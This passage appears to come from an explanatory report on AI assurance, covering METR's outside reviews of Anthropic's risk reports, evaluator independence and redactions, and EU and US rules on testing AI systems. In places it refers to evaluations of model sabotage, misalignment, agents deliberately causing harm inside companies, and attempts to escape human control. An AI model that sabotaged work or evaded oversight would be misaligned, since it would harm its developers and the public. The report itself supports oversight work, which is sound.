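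The model also has little influence of its own. It can't refuse to sign, and it can't ask to see a director unless the company gives it a way to. The company therefore has to require someone to answer its criticisms.

A dependent reviewer's objections can be much more informative than its approval. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 sections of reports, and 200 of them claim more than the evidence supports. A lenient reviewer objects to 30% of the bad sections and 2% of the good ones, which makes 60 correct objections and 16 mistaken ones, so 79% of its objections are correct. But of the 924 sections it approves, 140 are bad, or about 15%, compared with 20% before the review. So Anthropic should take the model's criticism of that one section seriously, but readers can infer much less from its lack of criticism of the others.

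A quick review is also easy to repeat, so a company could run ten 24-minute reviews in four hours and publish the mildest. There's no sign that Anthropic did this, and a developer can rule it out by limiting repeat reviews in the way the FDA recommends limiting retests. Someone who didn't write the report should choose the documents, and a second model from a different company could review the same ones, although its errors wouldn't be fully independent either.

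A developer's own model doesn't count as an independent reviewer under the banking regulators' three conditions, though it can be a very good assistant to one. The company can test how good by planting faults in old risk reports. Staff could take twenty accurate sections, rewrite each to slightly overstate its evidence, and mix them with twenty unaltered ones. If the model found 18 of the 20 exaggerations, its estimated miss rate would be 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The company should give the same forty sections to its human reviewers, because it probably doesn't know their miss rate either.

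## Outside reviewers and the terms on which they work

Anthropic also shows its risk reports to outside reviewers, most often METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of the reports or of sections of them. These reviews are probably the best public record of what an outside reader finds in a developer's safety case.

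In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". METR had read drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge what the public was missing. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and again saw an unredacted version. The third review was much more critical.

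### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review dealt with the danger of automated research, which is that AI systems will do research by themselves, including research on better AI, faster than anyone can make the results safe. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

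METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in the employee survey. One was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a thousand, so the answers couldn't establish that the risk was very low.

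Five of the 16 had chosen a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The company doesn't seem to have questioned the other 11 again, so if three of them had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

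The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its first line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out" a higher level of danger, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Even 16 clear noes to a neutral survey would have been weak evidence, because if the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. METR also doubts that people are good at judging AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

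A more important objection was that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation in its argument. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's approach was reasonable in May, but Anthropic couldn't have taken it in February, because no company has evidence from months of public use when it is deciding whether to release a model.

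METR wrote two versions of the review. One covered the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, so it left out the complaint about the missing answer. METR published both and recommended the first. If it had published only the second, someone who read it with the corrected report might never have learned of the mistake.

### The factor of two

METR had found that the February report left out the possibility of a large speed-up without full automation. By the autumn, this possibility had become the main question. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for such a speed-up, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and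 AI must be a plausible cause of the difference. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gave investors the same message. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

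The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. If the estimate is 1.97 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 44% chance that the true factor is above 2. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was probably too high, and the best guess is 1.8, the chance is still 16%. An outsider who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have guessed a much lower chance.

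On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by that date. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the public got its early warning nearly four months late.

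### Who chooses the reviewer and who pays

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report and should at least do so next time. METR still reviewed two sections, by arrangement with the company. Who arranged the review may have made little difference this time, but a company that arranges its own reviews can also choose which sections are reviewed, and it can stop arranging them. The trust could remove that choice by requesting a review of every report before seeing the draft.

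METR took no money for its longest assessment of Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR still depends on developers for access, because it can't assess an unreleased model without their consent. Anthropic also still chooses its own evaluators, unlike the polluting plants in the Gujarat experiment, whose auditors were chosen for them.

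Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges is right to reject Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank can't send its supervisors away.

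The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to settle. Twice within about six months, METR published criticism that embarrassed the company. But in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 it accepted the company's overall view that the risk was low. Reviewers who were too friendly would produce that pattern, but so would honest reviewers if the risk really was low. The case for METR's independence would be stronger if METR one day rejected an overall rating and Anthropic invited it back.

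### What reviewers can see, and for how long

Outside reviews differ so much that the name alone tells a reader very little.

| Work | What the reviewers could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the February 2026 section on automated research | Unpublished evidence, the survey questions, answers to queries | Veto or redact it |
| METR's pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, unpublished evidence | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit |
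| METR's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model for 10 business days, benchmark scores, an interview | Edit it, subject to METR's final approval |
| METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact it |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of acceleration | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

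Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for the October review, and called the result "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check whether its argument is consistent, but have no way to see what its writers forgot. For example, Anthropic's February report gave a reasonable account of its biological weapons filters but didn't mention the 50,000 people using its models without them.

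A test of the model itself can also depend heavily on the developer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and its visible reasoning for 10 business days, and ran a few tests. It based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If Anthropic had scored a benchmark wrongly, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

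METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR test internal models for signs that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each developer before the public one. METR said the developers could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over it. METR could also compare the developers with one another, which a company's own evaluators can't easily do.

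The November assessment of Anthropic was the most in-depth. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, and they could ask researchers to explain them. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's conclusions about those models therefore depend on the company's records.

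In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, along with company equipment and desks in its offices. An embedded evaluator can come across a document that nobody would have thought to send. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Although Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator too, the point is a good one. An embedded evaluator who reads an odd message still needs to know whether it matters, and another evaluator should be able to repeat the test that follows.

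Outside evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also begin to think like its staff. Fixed terms would help, because new evaluators could take over before the old ones get used to accepting the same gap in a safety case. The new ones would need a few weeks to learn where everything is, which is a lot of time to lose when the whole team is six people.

### Vetoes, redactions and delays

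Anthropic had just announced better terms for its embedded evaluators when METR's October review appeared, but the old terms still applied to the review and let the company veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, none of which altered its conclusions. Anthropic could also have vetoed the critical review in May but allowed its publication.

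A company's veto over publication can do harm even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften drafts they fear the company will block. The veto does less harm if everyone knows the review is under way. Suppose reviewers find serious faults in 30 of every 100 reports, and companies suppress 20 of those 30 reviews. The public sees 80 reviews, 10 of them critical, and concludes that about one report in eight has serious faults. If the reviewers had announced all 100 reviews at the start, people would see that 20 were missing and infer that those were critical. In the spring, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, which gave the company a reason not to block an unfavourable result.

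Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto the reports of the six embedded METR employees. Anthropic can still require certain redactions, but METR can disclose that a redaction took place and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

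OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay is reasonable while engineers fix a security hole. But if a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, a 60-day delay means the public reads the assessment when the model is more than halfway to being replaced. OpenAI and its assessors could agree to limit the length of delays and to disclose when OpenAI has requested a delay.

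Redactions can also remove most of what a reader needs to check a reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers can examine the benchmark scores behind part of this estimate. Those scores imply a factor of about 1.9 in the main analysis and from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

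METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. The cause matters a great deal for the future because an AI that speeds up its own development could keep doing so, while a company can't keep doubling its staff. METR's reasons for this judgement are redacted from the public report, so even Cotra, a colleague of the people who made the judgement, had to take it on trust when writing about the report.

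Anthropic said that it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, because explaining what makes research twice as fast would help other developers do the same. But it would also justify redacting almost everything worth knowing about the subject, and Anthropic decides what to remove even though it benefits from secrecy.

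Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements they can't examine. Outsiders who see the evidence can point out bad inferences, and over time people learn which kinds of evidence to trust. A redacted report can't contribute much to that process, however careful its conclusions are.

A company could show the redacted material to more people without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions were necessary to get the report at all, but suggests that Congress should want to see the full version. A second evaluator could also read the same evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion. Some redactions could also expire, since details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026 will be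 much less useful to a competitor in 2028, but researchers could still learn from them whether METR was right.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI assurance levels to show how much an outside review can support. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust, roughly as in the better outside evaluations that already exist. At the second and third, they see progressively more and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them, and countries could rely on the results in a treaty.

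The proposal treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels still need research because, for example, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a company has told the auditors about every model it has trained.

The scale could prevent a common kind of false assurance. A reader who learns only that METR reviewed a report may imagine that the reviewers spent eleven weeks with the company's data, when they may have read one document. METR does disclose its access and the company's rights, but its May review mentioned the veto only in an appendix. Many readers will see only a headline, which might still include the scale's number.

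A high level would not mean that a system is safe, since auditors could work at the third level and conclude that the developer's safeguards are poor. Cotra raises the deeper problem that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could easily verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but an auditor of a frontier model would often have to invent the rules first. For now, the levels are easier to apply to questions such as whether a filter was running.

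The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment only as a complement to in-house testing. On that view, a developer needs outside help mainly when its own staff lack a skill, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders should check even a developer that has every skill it needs, because the public has no other way to know whether its claims are true. The METR reviews support the second view. Anthropic has plenty of people who know how to write a survey, but it took an outsider to point out that the lowest answer was "below 50%".

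### Security, cost and scarce reviewers

Developers worry that secrets could leak from any outside organisation with access. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed, but failed. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

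The risk of a leak grows with the number of reviewers. If each of four organisations has a 3% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is about 11%. Embedding evaluators with the developer reduces this risk, because they work on the developer's own equipment and don't need to take copies away. It also lets the developer see more easily what they are reading, so both sides should agree beforehand that the evaluators' notes are private.

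The largest developers can easily afford outside review. At an assumed $10,000 per week of a specialist's time, the November assessment would have cost about $270,000. METR's refusal of payment creates a different problem, because only organisations with donors can work for free. If outside review becomes routine, somebody will have to pay for it, preferably through a common fund that no single developer controls.

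The shortage of people is more serious. METR has staff embedded at Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors and ran the pilot with four developers. If its methods miss a certain kind of fault, they may miss it at every developer. METR would also lose its main source of evidence if several developers fell out with it at the same time. OpenAI's choice of four organisations with different specialities therefore makes sense, but it helps only if their scopes overlap enough for one to catch another's mistakes. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

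### Reviews that arrive after release

The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the research section 113 days later. If the company was by then improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in more than seven months. METR's spring review took 52 days from its start to the final drafts, and by then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for over two months.

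Testing before release can give a developer time to act on the results. METR recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 November, so Anthropic could have acted on a worse finding. METR (2026) thought the model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. However, METR had tested an early snapshot, and it learned much more about Anthropic before the release, so it advised readers to consult its later, broader assessment. An outside test of an early version, like an internal one, may not hold for the released model, so somebody should check what changed before the launch.

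Late reviews can still be useful. METR's criticism in May gave Anthropic a list of improvements for its next survey, and its November review probably made it harder for the company to keep describing the acceleration as less than twofold. But neither could have stopped the release of the model it covered. A developer that wants a review to inform its release decision should send reviewers the draft risk report when it sends it to its executives, and decide beforehand what happens if they disagree with the rating. The simplest rule would be to delay the release until the board has read the disagreement.

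The broadband company can't get METR to look at its refund tool, but it could hire a security firm for two weeks in November, well before the January price rise. The finance director should choose the firm and agree a fixed fee, payable whatever the testers find. The testers would get the full list of routes to the assistant, including the call centre's old connection, and permission to try others. The contract could let the company remove customers' names from the report, but the testers would send the unedited version directly to a named director before the product owner sees it.

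## What laws and standards require

No AI law would have required the broadband company to hire that security firm. The European Union doesn't treat billing assistants as high-risk, and California's and New York's AI safety laws cover only developers of the most powerful models. Even for the systems these laws cover, lawmakers have mostly left testing and approval to the company that wants to sell them.

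The table compares the EU's AI Act, the code of practice that goes with it, the two state laws and two voluntary standards. One comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and the other, ISO/IEC 42001, comes from two international standards bodies.

| Rule | Who tests | Must the tester be independent? | Who approves | If the assurance is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
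| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The company selling the system | No | The same company | Fines, or an order to fix or withdraw the system |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and many regulated products | The company, then an outside body | Yes | The outside body | The same, plus loss of the certificate |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and outside evaluators | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | Fines under the AI Act |
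| California's SB 53 | The developer | No | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | No | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Whoever adopts it | Partly | The organisation's leaders | No penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Whoever adopts it | Internal auditors must be impartial | Senior management | The certifier can withdraw its certificate |

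### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Before selling a system for a high-risk use, its provider (the company that develops it and puts its name on it) must complete a conformity assessment. This checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of them, including hiring, education and policing, assess their own systems.

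Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, then checks its technical documentation against the requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration that the system complies. The people who built the system may make these checks themselves, so a product owner could run the tests, approve the paperwork and sign the declaration.

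The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider in this area may assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards or an approved substitute. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which is an outside organisation approved by a national authority. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality system and documentation, and keeps the provider under surveillance afterwards. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, the notified body must run its own. Once the missing standards exist, more biometric providers will be able to assess themselves, which could reduce outside review.

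A provider can usually choose any notified body and pays it, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their pollution auditors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, partly changes this for a small group of systems, mainly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and gives the work to a notified body, which the provider still pays directly.

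AI in a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift follows that product's own procedure, which often involves a notified body.

Providers also make the first judgement about whether the rules apply to them. A system in one of the eight areas can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow task, such as checking a job applicant's professional registration against an official list. The provider must record its reasoning before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that flags life-threatening calls in an emergency queue is high-risk even if a human call-taker decides what to do.

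The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which should help with the problem of testing one version and releasing another. But the provider is again the first to judge whether a change is substantial. If the broadband company's assistant were high-risk, the developer who rewrote its instructions on Wednesday would probably have considered the change minor.

### Fines and postponed dates

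A provider that breaches its main duties under the Act can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for giving misleading information to authorities or notified bodies are €7.5 million or 1%. Small companies face whichever amount is lower, and the July amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger ones. For a newly covered company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching its main duties fell from €15 million to €3 million.

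The threat of a fine will do less to change the behaviour of a provider that sincerely over-trusts its tests than of one that knows it is doing something wrong, because the sincere provider doesn't expect to be fined. The possibility of an inspection may still make such a provider check its work. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, officials can enter a company's offices, copy its records and ask staff to explain them.

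No provider has yet had to complete one of these assessments. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It said that the technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. The delay is defensible, because companies would have had to do a lot of guessing to comply with unfinished standards.

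The transition rules are harder to defend. A system already on sale when the rules start doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years. Suppliers therefore have another deadline to rush for, and then a reason to put off design changes, including ones that would make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

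### Outside evaluators in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable of these pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and their developers must evaluate them, using either internal or external testing.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The Commission describes it as voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign it. The code's safety chapter applies to the models themselves, not to the systems that companies build on them. Signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the current state of the art.

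The Code goes further than the Act on independence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. Developers must give these evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the versions with the fewest safeguards. With that access, evaluators could check much more than whether a company's report is consistent.

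One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the new model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process. The developer makes that comparison, largely from its own tests. If those tests miss half of the models with a new danger, half of the models that most need an outside evaluation won't get one.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. That could easily happen, since a few organisations such as METR already work for several developers at once. But a developer can also make evaluators harder to find by starting late or offering poor terms. If the developer published what it offered, to whom and when, outsiders could judge whether its efforts were reasonable.

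Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four roles: oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. These roughly match the three lines model with a board above it. Assurance results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the developer can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the assurance work. An internal audit team could therefore meet this part of the Code.

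The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, but no regulator has to approve a release. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part. They can lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

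California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is about 18 hours of sales. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of twelve companies' policies, notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

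This kind of penalty also encourages developers to make vague promises. A commitment that a developer "may consider" outside testing is much harder to break than a promise of two weeks of it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies already used such language for major steps like pausing development. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks, including changes that weaken their promises.

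SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers who give false assurance normally believe it, so most cases would depend on whether the statement was reasonable. A court might have to decide, for instance, whether a developer can reasonably rate a risk as very low without listing everyone who has access to the model.

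New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. Neither requires an outside evaluator or state approval. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. That office could matter more than the fines, because its staff's job will be to read the companies' frameworks and ask questions about them.

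### Congress and the suit against OpenAI

Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none is law yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and they wouldn't need the company's permission to stay, unlike the evaluators that Anthropic has invited in.

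Courts may act before Congress does. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

If the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, its internal warnings will probably be important evidence. That could encourage other developers to act on warnings, but it could also lead them to write fewer down, which would make their internal reviews worse. A law requiring companies to keep records of objections and overrides would limit the second effect.

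### Two voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends that regular assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. It also recommends that organisations decide after the assessment whether development or deployment should go ahead, and that senior leaders take responsibility for decisions about risk.

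The broadband company's two analysts didn't build the assistant, so they would meet the first recommendation even while the product owner set their pay and wrote their annual reviews. Separating testing from building, as NIST recommends, helps reduce blind spots, but an assessor can meet that recommendation and still have a stake in the result.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess its risks, carry out internal audits at planned intervals and have senior management review the results. It must choose auditors so that the audits are objective and impartial. An outside certifier can confirm that these measures are in place, but certification is optional and the organisation picks and pays the certifier.

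An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not any particular model. A company could have good procedures, a valid certificate and a test that misses half of the faulty candidate models. A certifier that finds the company isn't following its procedures can demand corrections or withdraw the certificate. Losing the certificate can hurt a supplier whose customers insist on one.

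### A hospital buys a triage model

Suppose a Belgian hospital wants software for its emergency department, where staff decide which patients a doctor sees first. Under EU rules, who must assess the software depends on what its supplier intends it to do.

| What the software does | High-risk? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules ordinary appointments | No | Nobody has to under these rules |
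| Ranks waiting patients without a clinical assessment | Yes | The supplier |
| Gives clinical advice about each patient, in the lowest class of medical device | Yes | The supplier |
| Gives clinical advice about each patient, in a higher class | Yes | A notified body |

The first two rows follow examples in the Commission's draft guidelines. For the other two, Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that device law requires a notified body for all but the simplest devices. Few tools that advise on individual patients would be in the lowest class. Since the July amendments, a triage tool that is also a medical device goes through the device procedure, which now includes the AI Act's requirements.

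Self-assessment is therefore enough for the ranking tool in the second row, although it could do as much harm as the advisory one, since either could put a patient with a heart attack too far down the list. A supplier with an advisory tool might avoid the notified body by hiding the advice and showing only the ranking. According to Osborne Clarke, regulators will look at the marketing and instructions as well as the official description, so a supplier that hides the advice but still advertises better diagnosis would be taking a risk.

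The hospital also needs to know how often the tool misses urgent patients. Suppose the hospital has 60,000 emergency visits a year, and 2% of them, or 1,200, are life-threatening. At a miss rate of 5%, as measured in the supplier's tests, the tool would rank 60 of those patients too low. If the true rate at this hospital is 15%, it would rank 180 too low. With Epic's sepsis model, the supplier's figures were very different from a hospital's own.

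Neither kind of conformity assessment requires a test on this hospital's patients. Once the rules apply, the hospital will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool and monitor how it works. It won't have to measure the miss rate before it starts using the tool. But it could run the tool silently for two months, with staff making decisions as usual. That would cover about 10,000 visits, including about 200 life-threatening cases. At a miss rate of 5%, the tool would miss about 10 of those cases, so 30 misses would be far too many to blame on chance.

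If the ranking tool goes on sale before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change, a private hospital could use it indefinitely without anyone having assessed it under the Act. In a public hospital, the tool would probably have to comply by August 2030. Until the Act applies, the hospital has to rely on its contract instead. It could ask for the raw test results and for an assessor who neither built the tool nor reports to the sales department, and it could make payment depend on the silent trial. It should also be careful about using the tool for anything new, because changing the tool's purpose can make the hospital responsible for the developer's duties.

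### Whether mandatory independence helps

Supporters of mandatory outside evaluation argue that no company has all the expertise it needs, and that the public has little reason to trust results that only the seller has checked. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, makes both arguments. Companies' voluntary practices lend these arguments some support. Seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero for internal audit. The median score for risk governance overall was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. Most companies could therefore do much more than they had promised by using methods that a competitor had already adopted.

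Companies and trade groups that lobbied on drafts of the Code wanted external assessment to stay voluntary, arguing that the Act lets a developer choose internal testing. They also wanted more credit for other outside scrutiny, such as bug bounties and independent research after release. These can find faults that a short evaluation would miss, but most come too late to affect the decision to release.

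Critics also say that mandatory assessment creates paperwork and favours large companies. A €200,000 outside assessment would take 10% of a start-up's revenue if it earns €2 million a year, but only 0.002% for a company that earns €10 billion. The start-up may also run out of money while it waits for one of the few approved assessors. European legislators accepted part of this criticism when they amended the Act, because they found that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected. They gave smaller companies simpler documentation forms and lower maximum fines.

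The argument about size is much weaker for SB 53, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. It is strongest for the EU's high-risk rules, which cover a ten-person company selling software that ranks job applicants. Even under those rules, an outside certificate could help a small supplier, since a hospital has more reason to ask for proof from a start-up it has never heard of than from Epic.

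The best evidence on paperwork is still from Gujarat, where mandatory outside audits mostly gave false reassurance until the reform made them much more truthful. Both the old and new systems required audits by outsiders, but they differed in who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their measurements.

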